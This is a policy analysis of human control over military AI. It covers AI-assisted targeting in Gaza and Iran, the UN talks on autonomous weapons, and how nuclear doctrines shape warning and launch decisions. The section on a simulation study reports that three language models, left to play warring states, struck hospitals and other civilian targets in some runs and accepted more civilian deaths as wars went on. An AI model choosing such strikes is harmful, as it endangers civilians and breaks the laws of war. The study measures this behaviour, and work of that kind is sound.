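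Most governments also treat human approval of a conventional strike as a matter of degree. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate" human judgement, Britain wants involvement that suits the context, and Russia would let each state choose its own means of control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, France, Britain and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, but people who objected to it on principle were not much more hostile to military AI in general. A government that buys targeting software and keeps an officer to approve its output will therefore probably meet little public resistance.

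### From raw data to a strike

Suppose an army is looking for enemy rocket launchers around a town, and software helps at every step until the strike.

| Step | What the software does | What a state can claim | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals | People chose the sources | Whether the data are recent and suit this town |
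| Detection | Marks objects that look like launchers | People set the threshold for marking one | How many ordinary lorries pass the threshold |
| Ranking | Orders the objects by threat and urgency | A commander set the priorities | Whether anyone examines the objects near the bottom |
| Proposed weapon | Matches a bomb or missile to each target and estimates civilian deaths | An officer can change the match | Whether the estimate reflects who is nearby now |
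| Human review | Displays each proposal | An officer approves every target | Time per target, information shown and power to refuse |
| Strike | Guides the weapon | A person gave the order | Whether anyone looks for changes after the approval |

Some of the most important human decisions are made early and look technical. If the army sets the software to mark only objects it scores above 0.9, the list might contain 40. A threshold of 0.6 might produce 120, including more of the real launchers but also more fuel tankers and farm vehicles. Choosing the threshold means choosing how much risk to impose on civilians, yet an engineer may have done so months earlier for a different battlefield.

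Governments usually base their claim of human control on the review of proposed targets. If four officers each spend ten hours a day on review and divide 120 proposals among them, each proposal gets 20 minutes. If better software or a lower threshold for proposing targets raises the daily number to 1,200, each gets two minutes. The rules still require a person to approve every target, but the review is much weaker.

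The information shown to the officer matters as much as the time allowed for a decision. A red box labelled "launcher, 94%" gives the officer no basis for an objection. Showing the video, its age and the other objects that the software has mistaken for launchers would provide one.

The power to refuse can also mean little in practice. If an officer has to justify each refusal in writing but can approve with one click, and the commander wants a hundred targets by evening, refusals will be rare. A state could still truthfully say that a human approved every strike.

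### Israeli systems in Gaza

The most detailed public accounts of AI-assisted targeting come from Israel's war in Gaza after October 2023 and mainly concern two systems. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender deals with people.

The Israeli military has publicly described the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly. It says the system makes recommendations to analysts, and that the aim is for a person's own identification to match the machine's. Aviv Kohavi, who was chief of the general staff until January 2023, said in an interview that year that the armed forces had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. His figures don't show how many of the targets were correct.

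Lavender is far more disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in the magazine *+972* that the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said their superiors knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that the rules at times allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

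If all these figures are right and apply to the same list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could review all 37,000 in roughly 206 hours, or about five working weeks. These are rough calculations from anonymous testimony, and marking a person was not the same as striking one.

The military rejected this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful under international law and the military's own rules.

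The two sides disagree more about how officers used the software than about what it is. A database that cross-references sources is a target list if officers treat a name in it as enough to make someone a target, but a research tool if they use the name to start their own inquiry. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how many they refused would settle much of this disagreement, but only the military could publish them. The similar accounts of six officers are substantial evidence, but they cannot show how common the practices were across the whole force or how long they lasted.

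Even on the critics' account there was a human in the loop, because an officer approved each strike.

### Iran, Ukraine and a dispute over who sets the limits

The American counterpart, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven and is supplied by the software company Palantir. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists a May 2024 contract that expanded the system across the US military's combatant commands to merge sensor data and detect threats. It also lists several language models, including Anthropic's Claude, which became available on a classified network in November 2024 through Palantir and Amazon. Thunderforge, a project that began in March 2025, uses AI agents to draft plans and test possible courses of action, with human oversight built in.

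A year later the United States was at war with Iran. Jungherr and colleagues note that American air strikes reportedly relied on AI to select targets, and that press reports credited this with letting US forces hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. *The Washington Post* reported in March 2026 that Maven, with Claude built into it, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets and supplied their coordinates. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the system, so the count is not official.

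The number of strikes does not measure how much the software contributed. American planners had years to list fixed sites in Iran, and a large air force could have attacked many of them quickly without a language model. Reports of civilian casualties are also hard to interpret. A bomb can kill civilians because a model misread an image, but also because a person entered an old address or chose too large a weapon.

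In early 2026 the Pentagon quarrelled publicly with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its models. Anthropic would not permit their use in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose and declared the company a risk to its supply chain. The dispute shows that where governments have not agreed on rules, the limits may depend on a contract. A supplier can refuse a use, but a government can then buy from another supplier. Anthropic's condition on weapons was also fairly narrow, since it concerned systems that act without a person and did not prevent an officer from approving targets that Claude had proposed.

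Ukraine and Russia have gone further towards weapons that act on their own, though the evidence is contradictory. Ukraine reportedly killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024, according to Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons*. Russia has used fully autonomous drones to deadly effect, and Ukrainian companies are working on autonomous swarms, according to an AFP report in The Times of Israel, *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. But IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence that anyone is using fully autonomous lethal weapons, and describes the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under human control.

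Part of the contradiction probably comes from different definitions of autonomy. A pilot may choose a vehicle on a screen and let software steer the drone for the last few hundred metres, when jamming cuts the radio link. Some observers would call this drone autonomous because nobody controls it when it hits, while others would disagree because a person chose the target.

### What three language models chose to strike

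Drinkall tested how language models choose targets when no officer reviews the choice. The study ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation one model played six unnamed countries over 14 turns, and each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. The scenarios differed only in location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

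Half of the 30 actions were strikes. Five were on military targets such as an airbase, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on targets that serve both civilians and armed forces (dual-use targets), such as a bridge or a power plant. A deliberate attack on a civilian target is unlawful, but an attack on a dual-use target can be lawful, depending on the target's military use and the harm to civilians.

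The study used four measures:

- the average number of civilian strikes per simulation
- the average number of dual-use strikes per simulation
- the average number of civilian deaths to expect from each civilian or dual-use strike
- the expected deaths from the worst such strike in each simulation, averaged across simulations

Drinkall used three past attacks on each type of target to estimate deaths at 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. These estimates are crude because they ignore the time of day, warnings and the number of people nearby. Drinkall intends them only for comparing models.

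| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

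Every model attacked civilians in some simulations, and every model accepted more civilian harm per strike as the war went on. LLaMA-3.1 made significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini-2.5, but GPT-4o did not differ significantly from either. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes, and the location of the war made little difference overall.

In a simulation, six countries taking three actions per turn over 14 turns could take 252 actions. If they chose at random, about 42 of these would be civilian strikes. Even LLaMA-3.1 made fewer than four, so the models clearly avoided civilian targets, though not always.

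The strikes were also concentrated in a few simulations. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation over 30 simulations, or 27 in total, and all of them occurred in five simulations, an average of more than five each. The figures for the other two models are similar. A model that looked harmless in most tests could therefore attack civilians repeatedly once a war had taken a certain course, and a buyer who tested it only a few times might never see this.

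Drinkall warns that the long menu of strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human baseline. Officers playing the same game might have done worse. The three models are also several generations old, and armed forces would adapt a model before using it. The menu labelled a hospital as a hospital, so the study tested whether a model would choose a target identified as civilian. In a real war, the software may well misidentify a hospital.

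### The talks on autonomous weapons up to November 2026

The main negotiations take place under the CCW, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. Its review conference in December 2021 agreed only to continue discussions. Reuters' *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* named Russia, India and the United States among the countries that doubted the need for a new treaty.

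The CCW Group of Governmental Experts then worked from 2024 to 2026 on "elements" that a future agreement might contain. Its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and delegates argued for much of a week about the missing "identify", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

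The extra word may narrow the definition. Suppose an analyst identifies a column of tanks on a video, and a munition then chooses one and attacks it. The earlier wording covers this weapon because it selects and engages a target without a person. Under the later wording, a government could argue that the weapon isn't covered because a person identified the tanks. India's definition, which requires "cumulative execution" of the three tasks, has the same effect.

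The December draft also closed a loophole by specifying that a weapon remains autonomous even if an operator sets the parameters of its targets. A munition that searches an area for any radar on a stored list would therefore count as autonomous, even though a person wrote the list. France would probably call such a weapon only partly autonomous, so it would have to accept a broader category than its own.

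The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text defines these weapons, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply. The adoption is significant because Russia and the United States could each have blocked it.

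The two countries used that power to weaken the text. According to Human Rights Watch, they were among the states whose demands removed references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Russia had told the UN a year earlier that the last four terms politicise the discussion. The final text also covers only humanitarian law rather than all international law. That probably suited India, which does not accept that human rights law binds it in armed conflict.

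Consensus also hid different interpretations. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the words "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. A state that wants such a treaty could interpret the same words as a first step towards one.

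On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee voted on a resolution that called for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. Comparing it with the committee's earlier votes shows how positions have moved:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
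| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Included Russia and the United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The 2023 figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and the 2025 figures from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Support in 2026 was no higher than in 2023, but the request was much stronger than in 2023, when the committee asked mainly for governments' views and a report. India used to oppose these resolutions but voted for the one in 2025 and did not oppose the one in 2026. The United States has moved from support to opposition. China abstained in all three years, and The Times of Israel quotes a French researcher who calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

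A vote in New York cannot bind the members of the CCW. At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed immediate negotiations on a rule book. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. IBTimes UK reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, and that no other state supported this. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the dispute forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, and lists Israel among the states that opposed binding rules.

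Delegates reached agreement early on 21 November, after talking all night. The expert group will spend two years working out an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on a weaker verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports it as "develop", and the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) as "elaborate".

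The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the group's task has grown from listing elements to drafting an instrument, and the United States got two years instead of the five it wanted, but any member can still refuse a binding text in 2028. China and India gave up very little, since China says it would support a treaty only once conditions are mature and India wanted the work to stay in the CCW.

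### Software that proposes targets but does not fire

None of this would regulate Lavender or Maven as their users describe them. The draft definition covers a weapon and its technology when they attack "without intervention by a human operator". Software that lists targets for an officer to approve is not a weapon, and the officer's approval is an intervention. It belongs to a separate category, decision-support systems.

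The proposed rules can produce perverse results. They would cover a single munition that searches empty desert for an hour and attacks only radars, but not an operation in which software lists 400 people in a city and officers approve each name in 20 seconds. The second operation threatens far more civilians and may involve hardly more human judgement.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. It would limit other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would rule out a bridge that an army is using. Even these strict limits would not apply if an officer approved each strike. Drinkall argues that people in the long debate about lethal autonomy risk overlooking the language models that armed forces are already bringing into command.

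There are reasons to keep decision support out of a weapons treaty. Existing law already holds the officer who approves a target responsible, as Russia points out. The category is also very broad. Mapping programs, translation tools and weather models all support targeting decisions, and few governments would accept an international review of each. Some of this software protects civilians, for example by warning that a proposed target is next to a school.

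The strength of the legal argument depends on the quality of the review, because an officer who has 20 seconds and a score cannot take the precautions the law requires. States could also make the category much smaller by limiting a rule to software that proposes a specific person or object for attack, which would exclude maps and weather models. The ability to warn about a school is a good reason to allow such software, but it does not justify exempting the software from testing.

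Russia and Pakistan have shown some interest in discussing such software. The General Assembly's resolution on military AI and the summits on responsible use are broad enough to include it, but neither produces binding rules. The software also matters beyond conventional war, because it could help an army find a rival's mobile nuclear missiles.

A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could make the problem worse. An army could connect targeting software to an armed drone, have an operator press "approve" every few seconds, and argue that the drone was no longer an autonomous weapon, although almost nothing about the attack had changed. To prevent this, the expert group would have to define "intervention" by how long the operator has to decide, what they can see and whether they can refuse.

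## How nuclear doctrine and chains of command change what human control means

A government's promise that a human will decide on nuclear use means different things under different doctrines, because doctrine largely determines how long that person has to decide and on what evidence. If the government plans to fire before incoming missiles land, the person has to decide within minutes from sensor data alone. If it will retaliate only after a nuclear explosion on its territory, its leaders will know without sensors that an attack has happened, but they must find out who attacked, and somebody with the legal power to decide has to survive.

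After confidential discussions among experts from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, Saltini found signs in 2023 that the five brought AI into nuclear command in different ways, reflecting their doctrines, military cultures and civil-military relations.

### Who may give the order

According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, the American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. India and Pakistan each give this authority to a council. Su and colleagues describe India's arrangement, which the government published in 2003. Pakistan set out its own in the National Command Authority Act of 2010. Saalman's account of China relies on a 2024 American study, so it is an outside interpretation.

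| State | Who may authorise nuclear use | What is public about speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | Possibly under 10 minutes to decide | Congressional Research Service |
| Russia | The president | May respond once reliable data show a missile launch | Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine |
| China | The Central Military Commission, headed by Xi Jinping | Orders would probably go straight to launch units | Saalman |
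| Britain | The prime minister alone | Submarine on patrol normally at several days' notice to fire | British government reports and policy statements |
| France | The president alone | No timetable given | France's 2025 strategic review |
| India | The Political Council, chaired by the prime minister | Plans for retaliation after an attack | Su and colleagues |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | No timetable given | National Command Authority Act, 2010 |

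These arrangements affect where people can still catch a mistake by software. In the United States, they have to catch it before the president decides, because an order based on a false warning may look lawful. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has written that officers must follow legal orders from a competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

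The outside world knows less about Russia and China. The Russian defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly have briefcases for transmitting an order, as the president does, but it is not publicly clear whether the president needs either official to take part. China has not explained whether Xi could decide alone or would need the rest of the Commission to agree.

Britain has an unusual arrangement in case an attack kills its leaders. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. A commander may open the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and no authorised successor is left. The instructions are secret, but the reported choices include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and joining an ally's forces. A human has made the decision, perhaps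 years before the war and without knowing who would start it. The submarine commander must make the strategic assessment with few sources of information. If software helped the commander judge whether the government still existed, a promise that the prime minister decides would not protect against the software's errors.

A council offers more chances to object but takes longer to assemble. India's Executive Council advises the Political Council, and a cabinet committee has reviewed the targeting strategy for retaliation and the procedures for each stage of alert and launch. This arrangement suits a country that intends to retaliate after an attack much better than it would suit one that had to decide within a few minutes.

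### Launch on warning and no first use

Launch on warning concerns when a state fires. American officials prefer the term "launch under attack", which stresses that several independent sensors must report the attack first. Su and colleagues find this term misleading because the state would still launch its missiles before any incoming weapon had landed. Outside analysts have applied both terms to Russia.

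A no-first-use pledge limits the events that can justify a nuclear response. The United States has never made one, and its president could legally order a first strike. China and India have, although India's 2003 statement keeps the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. An Indian leader deciding whether to retaliate might therefore need laboratory results as well as radar data.

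A state can combine a no-first-use pledge with launch on warning, since a missile already in the air is an attack. But if it launched on a false warning, it would have used nuclear weapons first while believing it had kept its pledge. The pledge is therefore only as reliable as the state's sensors and the software that interprets their data.

Critics want the United States to give up prompt launch because haste could start a war by accident, and they cite the false warnings of the Cold War. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of prompt launch reply that the president can always wait and that advisers would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. They also think that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The defenders are right that the posture doesn't force anyone to launch, but their argument assumes that the data will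 look ambiguous to the people who see them. Software that turns doubtful signals into a single high-confidence figure would weaken that assumption.

### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

A missile launched from Russia would reach the United States in about thirty minutes. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the American procedure for such a launch.

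| Minutes after launch | What happens | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket plumes and send the data to command centres | "Almost instantaneously", according to Knight-Boyle |
| 1–10 | Warning crews report how confident they are; officials open an emergency conference, which the president may join | Notification possible within minutes, according to Knight-Boyle |
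| About 10 | Ground radars can confirm the missiles in flight | Knight-Boyle; depends on the launch point |
| 10–20 | Officers brief the president, who chooses an option or waits | Under 10 minutes, in estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service |
| 20–30 | Staff authenticate and send the order, and crews launch | What remains |
| About 30 | The first warheads arrive | Congressional Research Service |

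The sources give the length of the president's decision but not its place in the sequence, so the 10–20 row is an illustration. A launch from a submarine near the American coast could halve the total time to about fifteen minutes.

AI can save little time on detection, because satellites already detect a launch almost at once. It could save more time between the first alert and radar confirmation, for instance by combining the satellite signal with intelligence to produce an early estimate, but it could also do the most harm there. Knight-Boyle notes that the president may decide to launch before data from the ground radars arrives. A persuasive estimate at minute four would make that decision more tempting, even though the estimate would rest on only one of the two kinds of sensor that American procedure requires for a confirmed warning.

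The president can also wait for the attack to land. In some crises the president faces no deadline from an incoming attack, because he or she starts the process by asking the armed forces for a strike. A human is then in the loop from the beginning, and software would mainly influence the options and the description of the enemy, so a rule about warning systems would hardly apply.

### The same warning tool in two states

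Suppose two states buy the same AI model, which combines satellite and radar data to estimate the probability that an attack is under way. State A's doctrine allows it to launch on warning. State B will retaliate only after absorbing a strike, but it uses warnings to move its launchers and shelter its leaders.

| Error | State A, which may launch on warning | State B, which waits |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | May start a nuclear war by mistake | Disperses its forces needlessly, which a rival may see and answer |
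| Missed attack | Loses the chance to fire its silo-based missiles, though its submarines may survive | Loses the chance to disperse and shelter; with a small force, may lose most of its weapons |

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of failing to act on a real attack. Acting makes sense when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when:

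- *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The harm figures in this example are invented. For State A, launching on a false alarm does 1,000 units of harm, while failing to launch in a real attack does 10, because its submarines can still retaliate. It should launch only if *p*, the probability that the attack is real, is above 99%. For State B, a needless dispersal does 1 unit of harm and a missed chance to disperse does 10, so it should disperse once *p* is above about 9%.

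An engineer who set the model to raise an alarm at 10% would serve State B well but endanger State A if its officers treated the alarm as grounds for a launch. Human control also requires different work in each state. In State A, somebody has to challenge the assessment within minutes, and this check matters more because real attacks are rare. State B can disperse quickly after a weak warning, and its hardest judgements come after the explosion, when officials have to establish who attacked and whether more missiles are coming.

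Any alarm threshold in a warning system implies a ratio between the harm of a false alarm and the harm of a missed attack, so a political leader should know the ratio its software uses. Nobody can measure these harms, and people will disagree about them. Some would say, for example, that losing the ability to retaliate hardly matters once deterrence has failed.

### China's move towards an early-warning counterstrike

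China has traditionally resembled State B. The older Chinese view was that a force able to survive a first strike makes early warning unnecessary, as Cheng (2025) explains in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*. Cheng, who wrote the study for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, judges that China is now probably adopting an "early-warning counterstrike" posture, in which some of its silos would be on alert, ready to launch once sensors detected an incoming nuclear attack and political leaders gave the order.

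The physical evidence that China is preparing to launch on warning is fairly strong. Cheng lists large radars at five sites and three satellites that analysts believe provide early warning, although China describes them as communications satellites. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that part of the Rocket Force practised high-alert duty. In December 2025 it said that China had probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles "very likely intended to support" this posture, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). According to the same report, cited in Erickson (2025), China can detect a missile within 90 seconds and issue an alert after three to four minutes. The Heritage Foundation reports that China fired several long-range missiles in quick succession in December 2024, as launching from silos on warning would require.

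These three accounts repeat one Pentagon report, so they count as a single source, and the Pentagon has an interest in describing the threat as serious. The Edge Singapore reports that when asked about the claims, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused Washington of seeking a pretext to upgrade its own forces, but did not address the silos directly. The American reading has support from one Chinese source, Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force officer whom Su and colleagues quote as saying in 2020 that China could retaliate "before the enemy's nuclear weapons land". However, he was describing an ability, and he does not speak for the government.

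Other evidence suggests a more limited change. Cheng cites an estimate that China had fitted about 24 warheads to missiles in 2024, about 4% of the roughly 600 that the Pentagon believed it had. Higher readiness could simply allow a faster response after an attack, and loading a silo does not show that its crew has orders to fire on warning. Cheng finds no good evidence that China has abandoned its no-first-use policy, though Chinese leaders might reconsider it if they faced a threat to their survival.

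The details of China's launch-on-warning plans that matter most for human control are unknown. China could require two kinds of sensor to agree, keep the decision with one leader and retain the option of waiting for an explosion before retaliating, as the United States does. Or it could allow officers to launch under advance instructions. Cheng thinks this less likely because Xi has centralised power and repeatedly purged the Rocket Force's leadership. According to Su and colleagues, analysts have not directly linked AI to China's preparations for launch on warning. Still, quickly sorting satellite and radar data is an obvious use for it.

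If China completes this change, the difference between its position and America's will shrink. When Biden and Xi affirmed human control in 2024, American leaders had to be able to exercise it within minutes, while Chinese leaders could plausibly take hours or days. Hans Kristensen, an expert on nuclear forces whom Cheng quotes, expects the new posture to leave Chinese leaders only "a couple of minutes of deliberation". With less time to catch a false alarm, China would need safeguards similar to America's. That could make a common rule easier to write, but the lost time would also put everyone at greater risk.

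### Perimeter and Russia's 2024 doctrine

Accounts by retired Soviet officers differ on whether the launch-order system Perimeter kept humans in control. Valery Yarynich, a former rocket forces colonel who worked on it, said a senior leader had to switch it on in a crisis. Sensors then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions, and the system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, instead described a system that would send the order automatically.

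On Yarynich's account, humans controlled Perimeter at two points, when a leader activated it and when the crew decided to launch. He also argued that it made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who doubted a warning could switch it on and wait. The earlier formula supports this argument, because a system that secures retaliation reduces *M*, the harm from missing an attack, and so raises the certainty a leader should demand before launching. But the crew would have to act on evidence from the sensors and the silent radio links, and a technical failure could produce some of the same evidence.

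Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. It is unconfirmed whether the system still has a crew, how far Russia has modernised it and whether it uses AI. In December 2024 Karakaev said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", according to Su and colleagues. His statement makes a fully automatic system less likely, but does not rule one out in the future.

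Russia's November 2024 nuclear doctrine widened the range of events its leaders may have to judge. Like the 2020 version, it allows nuclear use after reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. It now also allows nuclear use after reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border. The doctrine lowered the threshold for a nuclear response to conventional attack from a threat to the state's existence to a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear-armed state takes part in or supports it.

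Software could count the drones and predict where they will go, but no measurement could establish whether a threat is "critical" or whether another government's help amounts to support. Ukraine has sent large numbers of drones across the border without provoking a nuclear response, so the new condition permits such a response but does not automatically trigger it. Human control of strategic assessment in Russia therefore has to include political judgements that a country answering only nuclear attacks would not have to make.

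### When retaliatory forces become easier to find

Launch on warning becomes more attractive when a government doubts that its weapons would survive a first strike. Pakistan could have such doubts if Indian software tracked its mobile launchers, and Shanahan sees the same risk for submerged submarines. He says the danger would grow if a rival combined this tracking with automated launch procedures. A 2024 study from Lawrence Livermore, which Su and colleagues summarise, argued that better sensors and AI might expose even American submarines, and proposed truck-mounted long-range missiles as a backup. In late 2023 the United States, Britain and Australia planned to test AI that analyses sonar data to track Chinese submarines.

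Conventional weapons can create the same fear. Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. During the May 2025 war, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at targets including the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said his country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of these missiles carried a nuclear warhead.

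*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes India's strike as an attack on infrastructure related to nuclear weapons. This goes somewhat further than Su and colleagues, who place the base near the command centres but do not say that India aimed at them. Su and colleagues' evidence for AI guidance in the missiles comes from an article by a Pakistani research institute, so it deserves some caution. The adviser's figure of 45 seconds illustrates the problem well, even if he exaggerated. A council cannot meet in that time, and because radar cannot detect what is inside a warhead, an AI model's classification would be a guess based on the missile's type, its path and the state of the war.

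A weaker state can respond by building more missiles, moving them more often or hiding them better, all of which leave decisions with people. It can also launch on warning, give local commanders authority in advance or automate part of its response. These last three options are cheaper and quicker, but they leave less time for human judgement. In the earlier calculation, State A needed to be 99% certain of an attack because its submarines made missing one tolerable. If its leaders came to believe that a first strike would destroy everything, and valued that loss at 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 50%.

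The threat may well be smaller than this suggests, because an attacker has to find nearly every weapon at about the same time. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of destroying each mobile launcher has a 60% chance of destroying an entire force of 10, but only a 0.6% chance of destroying an entire force of 100. Locations also go out of date. In half an hour, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can move up to 20 kilometres in any direction, which leaves the attacker an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres to search. The defender can also use decoys, and AI can help it hide as well as help the attacker search.

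The Tsinghua researchers who warned in 2018 about the tracking of mobile launchers called the instability caused by AI "not completely unsolvable", because a state can harden its silos and keep a force that would survive an attack. Saalman reports that they also thought better reconnaissance could calm a crisis by giving distrustful governments more credible information about each other.

This counter-argument works best for large, varied forces. It is weaker for a country with few launchers, and weaker still if one breakthrough exposes all of them, because the 95% chances are then no longer independent. Governments also have to act on what they fear a rival can do, since the rival will not share its tracking data, so even a search tool that performs badly could frighten a country into a more dangerous posture.

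### Which differences a common rule could accommodate

Some rules would require certain states to change their doctrine. A ban on launching before a nuclear explosion would remove options that the United States and Russia have now, and that China would have if it completes its new posture. A minimum of thirty minutes for deliberation would have the same effect. Kimball wants governments to move away from prompt retaliation, but this concerns when to fire, and agreeing on what human control means would not settle it. A rule that somebody must authorise each strike after the attack has begun would also exclude a British letter that orders retaliation and the automatic strike in North Korea's 2022 law.

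Other differences require only different procedures under a shared rule. For example, states could require a person to check each AI-generated warning against separate evidence, whether a president or a council makes the decision. In the United States, this could be the officer who already assesses missile attacks. In India, it could be an official who reports to the Executive Council and also examines seismic and radiation data after an explosion. A no-first-use policy is compatible with this rule because it determines which event permits a response and leaves open who checks that the event took place.

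Su and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with their shared concern about launching on warnings generated by AI. A rule requiring officers to compare separate sensor reports before a launch would be difficult for a state whose warning time is shorter than the comparison takes. If Pakistan really has only 45 seconds of warning, no officer could compare the reports before a BrahMos missile lands. Pakistan could still accept the rule, but only by waiting for the impact before deciding on a nuclear response.

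## Can states agree on human control and check it?

A shared rule on human control is useful only if rivals mean the same thing by it and have some reason to believe the others are following it. The United States and China are the best test case. Their presidents discussed human control of AI in Lima in November 2024, in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen two months later, and officials described the results each time.

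| Meeting | Who announced it | Main wording | Does the other side's account match? | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 16 November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | White House | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | Nuclear authorisation |
| Washington, 24–25 September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Both governments | United States: a dialogue and an incident channel. China: "AI must be kept under human control" | On the dialogue and the channel, but not on what to call the technology | None named |
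| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on television | No "major military operation" without a human | China's account contains no promise about military decisions | The launch of "major" operations, undefined |

### From Lima to Shenzhen

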